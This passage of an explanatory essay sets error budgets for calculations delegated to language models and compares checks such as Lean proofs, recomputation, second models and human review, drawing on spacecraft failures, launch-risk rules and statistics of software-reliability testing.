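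The next step is to list the possible consequences of an error in either direction, whether large or small. The orbiter came in too low, but an opposite error could have left it too high for its planned orbit. The list should also cover work that depends on the result indirectly. The Mars Polar Lander was due to send its data to Earth through the orbiter, so after the loss NASA had to plan on using an older spacecraft as the relay.

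Severity and reversibility need separate grades, because a severe error may be easy to undo for a while. The wrong unit was harmless as long as the navigators could still correct the path, and it was fatal once the spacecraft reached Mars. A remedy should count only if somebody has prepared it. The orbiter's team had an emergency burn in its plans, but without finished analysis, tests or procedures the burn was not available when they needed it. (The FDA's grading of models for drug decisions also weighs the consequence of a wrong decision, together with how much the decision depends on the model.)

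The acceptable error rate also depends on who else would catch the error, with what data and by when. A crash is easy to detect, since a simple timer can show that the program has stopped. But in 87% of the incidents that Prokop collected, the software kept running and did the wrong thing. These incidents became known because something went badly, so the figure doesn't give the share among all software faults. It suggests, though, that an alarm for crashes would miss most of the dangerous cases. Of the same incidents, 13% began in configurable data, as the Titan loss did, and tests of the program code alone can miss these.

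The answers lead to the error budget. Let H be the largest probability of the harm that the decision-maker will accept, and let s be the share of undetected errors that would lead to that harm. The budget B is then

B = H / s

Suppose an operator accepts a 1 in 10,000 chance (H) of losing a mission through a wrong calculation. If one undetected error in ten would be fatal (s = 0.1), because later corrections would make up for the rest, the budget for undetected errors is H/s, or 0.1%. An operator with no evidence about s should set it to 1, which makes the budget equal to H.

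Where only money is at stake, we can set H based on the price of better checks. The Titan failure cost $1.233 billion, so on such a mission every 0.1 percentage points of loss probability costs about $1.2 million on average. A check that removes this much risk is worth buying if it costs less than that.

### A worked budget

Take a job of 200 delegated calculations, all of which have to be right. The model gets 1% of them wrong, and the check has a miss rate of 5%. The probability that any one calculation yields an undetected error is 0.01 × 0.05 = 0.0005. For the whole job, the probability of at least one is

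1 − (1 − 0.0005)²⁰⁰ = 9.5%

A check that catches 95% of errors cuts the share of jobs with an undetected error from 87% to nearly 10%. That is a large improvement, but someone who hears the 95% figure might not expect so many jobs to still contain an error.

Running the calculation backwards gives the miss rate that a budget allows. For a job of n calculations with a budget B, the probability of an undetected error in each calculation can be at most 1 − (1 − B)^(1/n), which for small budgets is almost exactly B / n. Dividing that by the model's error rate gives the highest miss rate the check can have. With a budget of 0.1% for the 200 calculations, each can have an undetected error about 5 times in a million, so the check can miss only 1 error in 2,000, which is one hundredth the miss rate of the 5% check.

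| Calculations | Model's error rate | Budget for the job | Undetected errors allowed per million calculations | Errors the check may miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 200 | 1% | 1% | 50 | 1 in 200 |
| 200 | 1% | 0.1% | 5 | 1 in 2,000 |
| 200 | 0.1% | 0.1% | 5 | 1 in 200 |
| 10 | 1% | 0.1% | 100 | 1 in 100 |

The last row shows the effect of grading calculations by reversibility. Suppose 190 of the 200 calculations concern steps the operator can correct later, and only 10 concern burns that nobody can undo. The strict budget then applies only to those 10, so a check that misses 1 error in 100 is good enough for them. The other 190 get a looser budget. This is often easier than improving the model or the check, but it depends on judging honestly which steps are reversible.

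Dividing the budget by n is safe even if the calculations tend to fail together. The average number of undetected errors in a job is n times the error rate times the miss rate, and the probability of at least one cannot exceed that average. The source of the miss rate matters much more. It has to be the share of the model's own errors that the check accepts, because a check that reliably finds typing mistakes may do far worse with a plausible but wrong equation, the kind of error a model with code tools is more likely to make. Showing that a check misses no more than 1 error in 2,000 also takes thousands of known errors.

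A stricter check usually also rejects more correct results. In a job of 200 calculations with a 1% error rate, about 198 results are correct, and a false alarm rate of 5% would reject about ten of them. A person or an older method then has to handle those ten. If the operator hasn't planned for this, people will be under pressure to override the check.

Leveson gives reasons to distrust this kind of arithmetic. She argues that safety is a property of a whole system and can't be judged for one component in isolation, and that attempts to extend probabilistic risk assessment to software-intensive systems have had little success. The Titan reviews support her, since each review did its own part and left gaps between them. An error budget for the model alone would be open to the same criticism, but a budget for a written context of use is less so, because it covers the result, the checks and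 what people do with them. Even so, it works better as a requirement than as a prediction. If the Titan team had asked for evidence of a 1 in 2,000 miss rate on the constants to be used in flight, somebody would have had to test those constants.

### Limits on casualties and limits on errors

US federal regulations already set numerical limits on the risk from rocket launches (14 CFR 450.101). A licensed launch may cause at most 0.0001 expected casualties (deaths or serious injuries) among the public, or an average of one casualty in 10,000 launches. Each member of the public may face at most a one-in-a-million chance of becoming a casualty per launch. Separate limits cover people who work at neighbouring sites.

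These figures measure expected casualties, so none of them can serve directly as an error budget. An analyst calculates expected casualties by multiplying the probability of each kind of failure by the average number of casualties it would cause, then adding the products. Suppose an undetected trajectory error has a probability of 0.1% and would cause 0.1 casualties on average, because the rocket might fly over a town. That error alone contributes 0.0001 expected casualties, which is the whole allowance. If the route crosses empty ocean and the average is 0.001 casualties, the same error uses a hundredth of the allowance. The operator could then accept a 10% chance of such an error without exceeding the limit, though no customer would launch a satellite at that risk.

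The two spacecraft losses in 1999 cost over $1.3 billion together but hurt no one, so neither would have counted against a limit on casualties. Such a limit protects people on the ground, and the mission needs a separate limit on the risk of failure.

Checking against a casualty limit can also miss an error, because operators show by calculation that they meet the limit. If an operator calculates 0.00005 expected casualties but has entered a population density ten times too low, the true figure may be 0.0005, five times the limit. Anyone who delegates the risk analysis to a model therefore needs an error budget for that analysis too.

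### Absolute, comparative and cost-of-delay yardsticks

The budget formula doesn't specify how to set H, the acceptable probability of harm. People who argue about delegating work to machines tend to use one of three standards, and a model can meet one while failing another.

The launch rules use an absolute limit. This is most justified when the people at risk did not choose the risk and gain little from it, like the residents below a flight path. The limit gives them the same protection whatever the operator's past record, and the operator cannot renegotiate it after seeing the results. A past record can mislead, as it did in the Titan programme. According to the accident report that Leveson quotes, the quality engineers rated the generation of constants as low risk because it had caused no problems before. An absolute limit would have made them look for evidence about the constants themselves.

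But an absolute limit can also keep a worse method in place. People let errors through too, as they did with Titan, when one person made a typing mistake and another overlooked it. Suppose the engineers who now do the 200 calculations have a 3% chance of letting at least one error through, and a model with its checks has a 1% chance. If the operator rejects the model because it exceeds a limit of 0.1%, the risk stays three times as high as it would be with the model. This is the best argument for a comparative standard, which requires only that the new method do no worse than the people or software it replaces.

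A fair comparison needs a measured error rate for the old method, which organisations rarely have. The comparison also has to cover the whole process, including the colleagues who used to notice when something looked odd. It should be made per mission or per patient, at the volume the organisation expects to reach, because an organisation may run many more calculations once each one takes less work. For example, if an engineer and a model both let through 5 undetected errors per million calculations, going from 200 calculations to 20,000 raises the chance of at least one undetected error from 0.1% to 9.5%.

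Both yardsticks leave out the harm of delaying a medicine. Suppose a drug would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If the drug works, an extra check that delays it by three months means 250 deaths it would have prevented. For a programme just entering human trials, Chancellor's figures give a 6.7% chance of approval, which lowers the expected loss to about 17 lives. Once the developer has applied for approval, the chance is 91.8% and the expected loss is about 230 lives. The argument against delay therefore grows stronger as evidence for the drug accumulates, but it applies only to checks that hold up the programme, not to those that fit into the gaps between trials.

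Weighing the deaths caused by delay takes account of patients who die waiting, whom accident inquiries don't count. Used alone, though, this reasoning would have researchers drop most of the protection that volunteers have, which few people would accept. A three-month check that removes a 1% risk of killing six volunteers saves 0.06 lives on average, far fewer than the 17 lost to the delay. But the volunteers in London had no illness for the drug to treat, and they had agreed to take part in a trial that others had judged safe. An absolute limit on what may happen to them is the better starting point, as it is for the public under a rocket. The comparative standard is more sensible where an operator risks only its own money, or replaces one method with another at the same volume.

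The harm from delay is a good reason to look for faster checks. All six volunteers in London were in the care of hospital doctors within 16 hours of the infusion. Waiting a day between volunteers would probably have spared the other five after the first fell ill, and would have added only five days to the trial.

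## Choosing a check that does not repeat the model's mistakes

The error budget sets the share of errors a check may miss. Whether a check can stay within that limit depends on the kind of error. A program that recomputes an answer will catch almost every arithmetic error, but it will accept a correctly calculated answer to a misread request.

Suppose an operator asks a model to raise a satellite from a circular orbit 7,000 kilometres from the Earth's centre to a height of 35,786 kilometres, where a satellite above the equator stays over one spot. The operator means height above the surface, but the model treats the number as a distance from the Earth's centre. It calculates that the satellite must leave the lower orbit at 9.760 kilometres per second and will reach the top of its path at 1.909 kilometres per second. Both speeds are correct for the problem the model solved, but the operator's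 problem requires a departure speed of 9.883 kilometres per second. At the model's departure speed, the satellite's path peaks 6,378 kilometres too low.

The table lists six kinds of check, ordered roughly from least to most likely to accept a wrong answer to the problem as stated.

| Check | What happens | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-checked proof | A program tests every logical step | Any false step or gap | A formal statement that differs from the intended one |
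| Substitution | Someone puts the answer back into the governing equations | A wrong solution, however the model found it | Wrong equations or inputs |
| Recomputation | Validated software solves the same problem again | Slips in the model's code and arithmetic | Inputs and simplifications that both programs share |
| Simulation | Software plays out the plan in more realistic conditions | Effects that the simple equations leave out | Effects that the simulation also leaves out |
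| Second model | Another LLM solves the problem or criticises the answer | Misread requests and odd assumptions | Mistakes that both models make |
| Human review | A person reads the result | Misread requests and results that make no practical sense | Errors beyond the reviewer's time, knowledge or material |

The first four checks start from a problem already in mathematical form, so all four can confirm a correct answer to the wrong problem. A simulation would show the satellite flying to the wrong height, but only someone who knew the right height would notice. A second model or a person can check what "height" meant in the original request. Each strong check therefore needs one of these two weaker ones beside it, used only to compare the request with the formal problem.

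For claims about what a drug does in patients, an experiment has to take the place of the strongest checks.

### Machine-checked proof and the 722 manuscripts

Lean is a programming language for mathematics. A person or a model writes a theorem and every step of its proof in Lean, and a program checks whether each step follows from the earlier ones under fixed logical rules. The writer can mark a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add new axioms, so a reader has to make sure that the finished proof contains neither. After that, the reader has to trust only the checking program, the standard axioms and the statement of the theorem, which is usually far shorter than the proof.

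In August 2026, OpenAI released ten mathematical results. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* (2026) reports that each came with a formal proof in Lean that a machine could re-check. On 6 October, OpenAI released 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, grouped into 372 families of related results. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that only 42% of the results had a complete Lean proof.

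OpenAI withdrew three of the manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that two others depended on. In *New Math from OpenAI*, thezvi points out that all three came from the part of the release without Lean proofs. Lean catches this kind of error because the step after a wrong sign no longer follows.

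OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts, bringing the total to 17, or 2.4% of the release. This figure covers only one day of checking, so it is not an estimate of the error rate, and Leech and colleagues note that repairs are normal in research mathematics. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, expects most of the results to be correct or fixable but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He worries about the part of the release without Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). More than half of the release still had no Lean proofs in late November.

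The error rate among the unformalized results also depends on how many wrong attempts OpenAI had to filter out before publishing. According to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*, the company gave the model about 4,000 problems and claims progress on 372. If the model had produced a wrong proof for each of the other 3,628, a check that misses 1% of wrong proofs would have let through about 36, enough to make up a tenth of a collection of 372. The number would be lower if the model reported failure on many problems, as it may have. Sutherland wants OpenAI to publish the failures too, which would help outsiders estimate how many wrong proofs got through.

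### What a formal proof leaves open

Four days after the release, Leech and colleagues wrote that nobody had yet confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. Lean does not flag such a mismatch, because a proof of a slightly different theorem is still a valid proof.

A written proof can also differ from its formal version. In *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) asked GPT-6 Astra to translate a faulty school-level proof into Lean. The proof was meant to show that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1, which is true. But it factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which is negative at x = 0, instead of (x − 1)²(x + 1). The model returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors. Someone who saw only that Lean had accepted the translation would have concluded that the faulty proof was sound.

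Bastounis and colleagues found a similar mismatch in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids. OpenAI announced the proof in September with a Lean version. One estimate in the written paper bounds a function using four more derivatives of the input than of the output, whereas the Lean version uses five more and so proves something weaker. The researchers claim only that the Lean code does not verify the written proof, not that the written proof is wrong. Hansen thinks the code does reflect a solution to the problem, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two distinct proofs.

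The formal version may be enough for a mathematician who wants to know whether the theorem holds. An engineer is more likely to put an intermediate formula from the paper into a program, and Lean may not have checked that formula. The safe course is to use only statements that appear in the formal version.

Bastounis and colleagues also argue that no computer program can resolve every ambiguity in mathematical prose. They classify the problem as harder than deciding whether an arbitrary program will ever stop, which computers provably cannot do in general. This worst-case result does not prevent a specialist from reading one short theorem and seeing what it means. A public leaderboard for formal proofs run by Lean uses this kind of review before accepting each new problem, then uses software to verify the solutions.

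A formal proof could show that a spacecraft obeying certain equations never enters a forbidden zone, but not that its real thrusters produce the force assumed in those equations.

### Substitution, recomputation and simulation

Substitution needs far less preparation. Between burns, if only the Earth's gravity acts on the satellite, its energy per kilogram stays the same:

v² / 2 − μ / r = constant

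Here v is the speed, r is the distance from the Earth's centre, and μ is 398,600 cubic kilometres per second squared, a measure of the Earth's gravity. The product r × v must also be the same at the lowest and highest points of the path. The model's figures give about 68,320 for the product at both points and about −9.3 for the energy, so they pass. If the model had wrongly given 1.809 for the second speed, the product there would have been 64,737, and anyone with a pocket calculator could have rejected the answer.

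This check ranks above recomputation because it does not depend on how the model found the answer, whereas a second program may use the same method and share its weaknesses. But the check shows only that an answer is valid. A route can satisfy the equations and still use twice as much fuel as necessary, so showing that a route uses the least fuel requires an optimiser or a proof.

Recomputation is useful for comparing costs and for checking answers that are too complicated to substitute by hand. The software should have a record of correct answers on known cases and read its inputs from their original source. One of the Titan reviews compared the wrong constant with itself, and a program that takes the engine data from the model's own file would repeat that mistake every time.

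A simulation can include what the simple equations leave out, such as air resistance, an engine that delivers 1% too little thrust, or a burn that starts a second late. It ranks lower because its result depends on many assumptions and on which cases are run. For example, neither of the Titan simulations used the flight values.

### Why a second model may agree for the wrong reason

A second LLM is quick to set up and can read the original request, but it can make the same mistake as the model it checks (a common-cause error).

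Suppose two models each get 2% of results wrong, and the operator accepts a result when they agree. Out of 10,000 results, the first model gets 200 wrong. If the models err independently, the second is also wrong on 2% of those, so the operator accepts at most 4 wrong results (0.04%). If the second model instead repeats the first one's mistake half the time, the operator accepts 100 wrong results (1%), at least 25 times as many, even though the second model is as accurate as before.

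The 0.04% is an upper limit because two wrong answers must also match to pass the check. Two separate slips will rarely produce the same seven-digit number, so agreement on such a number is good evidence that neither model slipped. It doesn't help detect a shared misreading, because two models that both take the height as a distance from the Earth's centre will give the same wrong number.

Several groups have measured how often models make the same mistakes, mostly on multiple-choice questions. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) compared 37 models on more than 12,000 questions with ten options each. All 37 failed on 160 of the questions. If the models had picked among the nine wrong options at random, about 23% of them would have chosen the most popular one. On one question all 37 chose the same wrong option, and on six others 36 did. A faulty answer key would produce the same pattern,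 so some of these cases may not be the models' mistakes.

Models from different companies can make nearly identical errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that one model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although no public information connects the two. That pair is an extreme case, but the paper also found that accurate models generally share more of their errors than inaccurate ones, perhaps because their remaining mistakes come from misleading questions or from errors in widely used training texts.

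Replacing both models with better ones can therefore reduce undetected errors less than expected. If the first model's error rate falls from 2% to 1%, but the share of its errors that the checking model repeats rises from 50% to 80%, the rate of undetected errors falls only from 1% to 0.8%.

### When voting helps

*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that a majority vote among 15 models did worse than the best single model, with 84.3% of the questions right against 90.5%. At least one model had the right answer on 98.4% of the questions, so on about 14% the majority was wrong even though a correct answer was among the votes. When models failed, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average.

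These are legal questions with a few fixed answers, and the rates would differ for engineering work. But the result suggests that stopping to investigate whenever several models disagree would work better than taking a vote. One correct model would then be enough to prompt a check, whereas a vote would discard its answer if most of the others were wrong. The operator would also have to deal with more false alarms.

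Voting did succeed in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson and colleagues, 2025), where the task was the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, it takes just over a million moves. The system gave each move to a separate agent, discarded answers that showed signs of trouble, and collected more answers until one led the others by a set number of votes.

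The effect of such a lead is easy to work out. If each answer is right with probability p, and all the wrong answers happen to be the same, the wrong one wins with probability

1 / (1 + (p / (1 − p))^k)

If the model gets each move right 99% of the time (p = 99%, an assumed figure), then without voting it would almost certainly make a mistake somewhere in a million moves. If an answer must lead by three votes to be accepted, the wrong answer wins about once in a million moves, and the model solves the whole puzzle about a third of the time. Requiring a lead of four votes raises that success rate to almost 99%.

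The formula assumes that each new answer to the same question is independent of the earlier ones, which is nearly true for the puzzle. A known procedure determines the right move at every point, so a wrong answer is usually a slip that the next attempt will not repeat. The answers are short enough to compare exactly, and nobody has to interpret the request.

Voting makes a wrong result more likely when the model gives the wrong answer more often than the right one. If each attempt has a 40% chance of being right and an answer needs a four-vote lead to win, the wrong answer wins 84% of the time, compared with 60% for a single attempt. Many errors on realistic work seem to persist across attempts, since repeated runs of the same task in METR's data usually all succeeded or all failed. A model that misreads a height when planning a trajectory will probably misread it in the other votes too.

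### Making a second model more independent

A second model is still useful as a critic. Bastounis and colleagues showed GPT-6 Astra the doubtful passage in the Navier–Stokes paper, and in under four minutes it located the difference between four derivatives and five, in both the text and the code. Re-running Lean would not have found this. But they had told the model which passage worried them, so the episode does not show how often it would find such a mismatch unprompted.

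The operator can remove some of the causes that lead both models to the same mistake. The second model should get the original request, without the first model's equations or answer, and should write its own statement of the problem before calculating. Comparing the two statements exposes a misreading that comparing the numbers would miss. Using a different developer's model and a different source for physical constants also helps, though the Google and Writer pair shows that a different developer name does not guarantee different mistakes. To measure how often the check still misses errors, the operator can collect the first model's known errors and count how many the second accepts.

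### What people find when they review

OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that the correctness of research-level proofs is hard to establish without expert review. People are therefore the main check on the manuscripts without Lean proofs, but there are far too many of these manuscripts for them to review. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London went through 30 in his field, number theory. Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026) reports that he found seven relevant and only one formally verified. Another mathematician found even the roughly 40-page list of summaries overwhelming.

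Reviewers can lack the expertise to check a result, as well as the time. Infobae also reports that a mathematician could not understand the manuscript on one of his favourite problems. In October OpenAI said that its model had proved part of another famous problem, on the Yang–Mills theory in physics. The proof is 1,147 pages long, and a committee of five physicists is holding it back until they are convinced that it is correct, according to Hindustan Times. That is a sensible use of scarce reviewers, but few organisations could review every result this way.

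A miss rate for human reviewers would be more useful than these anecdotes. In *Examining Proposed Uses of LLMs to Produce or Assess Assurance Arguments* (2025), Graydon and Lehman, engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center, point out that supervising a model is a different task from doing the work, and that nobody knows how well people supervise. They call for experiments to find out. They also worry that automation will make the necessary thinking harder and tempt people to take shortcuts.

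Until such experiments exist, an organisation has to measure its own reviewers by planting known errors under real working conditions. A reviewer with eight hours has 24 minutes for each of 20 results but about 14 seconds for each of 2,000, so the share of errors caught at the lower volume would not be valid for the higher one. The planted errors should also resemble the model's own, with many misread requests and plausible but wrong inputs.

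A reviewer's trust in a model that is usually right is hard to reproduce in a test. Someone who reviews 50 results a day from a model with a 1% error rate will encounter an error every two days on average. At a 0.1% error rate, it will be one every 20 working days, and the reviewer can easily come to expect every result to be correct. Planting unannounced errors in the reviewer's normal work measures the miss rate under those conditions and gives the reviewer some practice in finding errors. Someone has to keep a list of the planted errors and make sure they are all removed before the results are released.

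A reviewer who sees "9.760" first may look for reasons why it is right. Requiring the reviewer to write down the destination orbit and a rough speed before opening the model's answer gives them a chance to notice if they and the model solved different problems.

### Models that write or assess safety arguments

Before a risky system goes into service, its developers often have to write a safety argument, or assurance case, that reasons step by step from evidence to a claim, such as "the system is acceptably safe". These documents can run to hundreds of pages, and some researchers have proposed using LLMs to write them or to look for "defeaters", facts that would undermine the argument. An operator could then have a model's result, a model's argument that the result is safe, and a model's review of that argument.

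Graydon and Lehman found 14 works on such uses, eight of which tested how well the idea works. In some, researchers quizzed a model about the notation for safety arguments, although the answers are in online manuals. Others tested whether a model could reproduce what people had written. One group asked a model for defeaters (reasons to doubt a claim) to 58 propositions in an argument about the Large Hadron Collider, and reported that it completely identified more than half of all defeaters.

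Even taken at face value, that could mean a miss rate of almost half. The examples were also older than the models' training data, so a model may have been repeating text it had seen, and they were small academic examples that left out much of what a real certification requires. Graydon and Lehman conclude that the studies had not shown that the tools work and that the tools remained "experimental".

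Their survey dates from May 2025 and they are openly hostile to the idea, so it is a poor guide to what models can write in late 2026. Their objections to the studies still hold, because a test that a model could pass from memory is uninformative however capable the model is. They also describe a misread request, in which a Google search about safety cases for "PES", presumably programmable electronic systems, produced an AI summary about personal protective equipment such as masks, gloves and body suits.

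The comparison they suggest is fair. If a model can supply typical defeaters, an organisation could put the same defeaters on a checklist for its engineers and test which method finds more of the flaws in a real argument. A model could still suggest objections for people to consider, but if it finds none, that should not count as evidence of safety until somebody has measured how many real objections it misses.

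### How false alarms disable a good check

False alarms affect how people treat later alarms, including real ones. If a model with a 1% error rate produces 10,000 results, a check that misses 5% of wrong results and rejects 5% of correct ones will reject 95 of the 100 wrong results and 495 of the 9,900 correct ones, so only 16% of its alarms are real.

Now suppose a new version of the model has an error rate of 0.1%. The same check now rejects nine or ten wrong results and about 500 correct ones, so fewer than one alarm in 50 is real. Almost every investigation will waste the time of the people who handle the alarms. They may start approving rejected results without looking, or ask to switch the check off, which is a reasonable request given the evidence they see every day.

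If operators dismiss 80% of all alarms, real and false alike, the check's miss rate rises from 5% to 81% (5% + 0.8 × 95%). The procedures still list the check, so anyone who reads them will assume that it catches 95% of errors. The engineers who explained away the low roll rates before the Titan launch similarly dismissed a real warning.

Many false alarms come from a tolerance that is too tight. Two correct programs that use slightly different values for the Earth's gravity will disagree in the later digits, so requiring an exact match will reject good results. The operator should base the tolerance on how large a deviation would matter to the mission. In the satellite example, the wrong departure speed differs from the right one by 1.2%, so a limit of 0.1% would catch it, provided the recomputation starts from the right height.

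Another remedy is to send rejected results to a second, slower check before they reach a person. If that check has the same error rates as the first and errs independently of it, then at the model's original 1% error rate the 590 alarms fall to about 115, of which 78% are real. However, the combined miss rate nearly doubles, to 9.75%, and the error budget has to allow for this. Whichever remedy the operator chooses, someone who is not under pressure to deliver should decide when to override an alarm, and the next measurement of the miss rate should include a record of the overrides.

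## How many tests support how strong a claim

Testing is the most direct way to find out whether a model and its checks stay within the error budget. A short calculation gives the number of tests needed, assuming that the tests are independent, resemble the real work, and are marked correctly. Correct marking is often harder to arrange than the tests themselves.

### A test without failures

Suppose a model gets each problem wrong with the same probability p, independently of the others. The probability that it gets through n problems without an error is (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, testers rule out any error rate that would produce a perfect score less than 5% of the time. Setting (1 − p)ⁿ equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the highest rate that they cannot rule out:

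p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3 / n

If a model makes no errors on n test problems, we can say with 95% confidence that it errs on at most about 3/n of such problems. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is −2.996. A perfect score on 300 problems therefore supports the claim that the model errs on at most 1% of them.

If the model makes one error, the limit rises to about 4.7 / n, and with two errors, to about 6.3 / n. A tester who expected no errors and saw one needs 58% more problems in total to support the same claim.

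| Claimed error rate, at most | Problems needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 4,700 | 6,300 |
| 0.01% | 30,000 | 47,000 | 63,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million | 6.3 million |

*The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) explains that the 95% figure means software worse than the limit has at most a 5% chance of passing the test. It is not the probability that software that passed is good enough. The difference matters when an organisation tries many models. If 20 models each have a true error rate of 1%, on average one of them will get a perfect score on 300 problems by luck, and the organisation will choose that one.

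The same table applies to testing a check. In each trial, the check is given a wrong result and fails if it accepts it. One of the earlier budgets required a check that misses at most 1 error in 2,000. Showing that a check meets this requirement takes about 6,000 wrong results, and the check has to catch them all.

### Why repeated runs count for less

Testers who are short of problems often run each one several times. But repeated runs of one problem tend to succeed or fail together, as they did in METR's data, so the second run tells the tester less than a new problem would. Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, the factor by which such grouping shrinks the useful size of a sample:

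design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of runs per problem, and ρ is the correlation between runs of the same problem. It is 0 if the runs are unrelated and 1 if they always agree.

Suppose a tester runs 300 problems 10 times each, and the correlation between runs of the same problem is 0.6. The design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.6 = 6.4, so the 3,000 runs count as about 470 independent trials. A perfect score then supports a claim that the failure rate is below about 0.6%, whereas a perfect score on 3,000 different problems would have supported a limit of 0.1%. With 100 runs per problem, the 30,000 runs still count as only 497 trials, and no number of runs on these 300 problems can bring the total above 500.

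The formula is exact for averages but approximate for a perfect score. The tester also can't estimate ρ from a perfect score, because the results don't vary. The tester has to take ρ from earlier tests of the same model or assume the worst case, ρ = 1, in which only the number of problems matters and the limit returns to 1%.

Different problems can also be related. If a program generates 3,000 trajectory requests from 30 templates, and results for requests from the same template have a correlation of only 0.1, the 3,000 requests provide about as much evidence as 275 independent ones.

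If test outcomes might be correlated, more successes do not always justify more confidence. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) describes an assessor who starts out 75% confident that a system fails at most once in 100,000 uses, and wants to claim that it fails at most once in 10,000. The assessor also allows some chance that the outcomes are correlated. As successes accumulate, the assessor's justified confidence first rises and then falls, because a very long perfect record could also mean that the test cases are too easy or that the answer key overlooks failures. In some of the paper's scenarios, a few scattered failures justify more confidence than none, because they are evidence against the successes all being correlated.

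### Failure rates that testing cannot reach

The most critical software requires failure rates far below any in the table. Civil aircraft designers work to a limit of one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this limit is not excessive, because a fleet of 1,000 aircraft that met it would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years.

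In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, NASA engineers Butler and Finelli calculated how much testing it would take to demonstrate that a system has a one-in-a-billion probability of failing during a 10-hour mission. Such a system runs for an average of 10 billion hours between failures. With one copy on test, the expected wait for a single failure is 1.14 million years, and with 10,000 copies it is still 114 years.

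Finding and repairing faults does not solve this problem. The two engineers fitted a trend to the failure rates of a program from which experimenters had removed six faults. If the trend continued, the experimenters would have to remove 23 faults to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let them vote. If each version runs once a second and fails once in a million executions, the chance that the vote fails in a given hour is about 1 in 100 million if the failures are independent, but could be as high as 1 in 100 if the versions tend to fail together. Testing cannot settle which is true, because joint failures could be a thousand times as common as they would be if independent, and a test lasting 100 years would probably still show none. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli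 cite, 27 versions processed a million inputs and failed together much more often than independent programs would have. The same problem arises with language models that share their mistakes.

Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar conclusion by a different argument. They found that software that has run for some time without failing has an even chance of running for the same length of time again without failing, if the observer has no other evidence. By the same reasoning, a model that has solved 3,000 problems without an error has about an even chance of solving the next 3,000 without one.

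Both arguments concern software that runs continuously, but many delegated calculations are less demanding. Butler and Finelli make an exception for slow systems that people can test quickly. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, testers could show that it meets the same target in about 1.3 years. They thought such systems were rare in their field, but a model that plans a few manoeuvres a week is an example. If each run takes a minute and the tester can run 1,000 at a time, the three million runs needed to support a one-in-a-million claim take 50 hours.

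The hard part is then finding three million different problems with trustworthy answers. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) explains that cheap computing has made very long tests feasible, so the main doubts now concern the test equipment and the procedure that decides whether an answer is right. For trajectories, a program can generate problems and check each answer by substituting it into the equations of motion, but a program cannot determine the true effect of a new drug on patients.

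The two researchers also reject the fixed limits, such as 1 failure in 10,000 uses, that others had attributed to their first paper. How strong a claim people can support depends on the system and the evidence they can collect about it.

### Starting from other evidence

One reply to the argument against testing is that testers usually have some evidence before they begin, such as how a previous version performed or how carefully the developers worked. Bayesian statistics combines this evidence with the test results. It starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible failure rate, and updates it after each result. However, a tester can get almost any answer by choosing a convenient prior.

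Conservative Bayesian inference limits that freedom. The tester states only what the evidence supports, for example a confidence θ that the failure rate is at most some target ε. The method then searches all the priors consistent with that statement for the one that makes the software look worst. If the tests are independent and show no failures, the worst prior puts everything else exactly at b, the rate the tester wants to rule out. The confidence that the true rate is below b is then

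θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − b)ⁿ]

Suppose the claim is a failure rate of at most 1 in 10,000, with 95% confidence, and the target is 1 in 100,000. The number of tests needed depends heavily on how confident the tester was before testing.

| Prior confidence in the target | Tests needed without a failure |
|---|---|
| 50% | 32,700 |
| 75% | 20,500 |
| 90% | 8,300 |
| 95% | none |

The ordinary calculation requires 30,000 tests. Good prior evidence can therefore replace most of the testing, but the claim then depends on that evidence, and in the last row it depends on it entirely. Littlewood and Strigini insist that strong prior beliefs need a scientific foundation. They also give a formula for trusting a developer's methods, in which after n successful products out of n, the next one succeeds with probability (n + 1) / (n + 2). Eight successful models would give the next one a 90%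 chance of success. But showing by testing that even one of those eight met the target of 1 in 100,000 would have required 300,000 tests without a failure.

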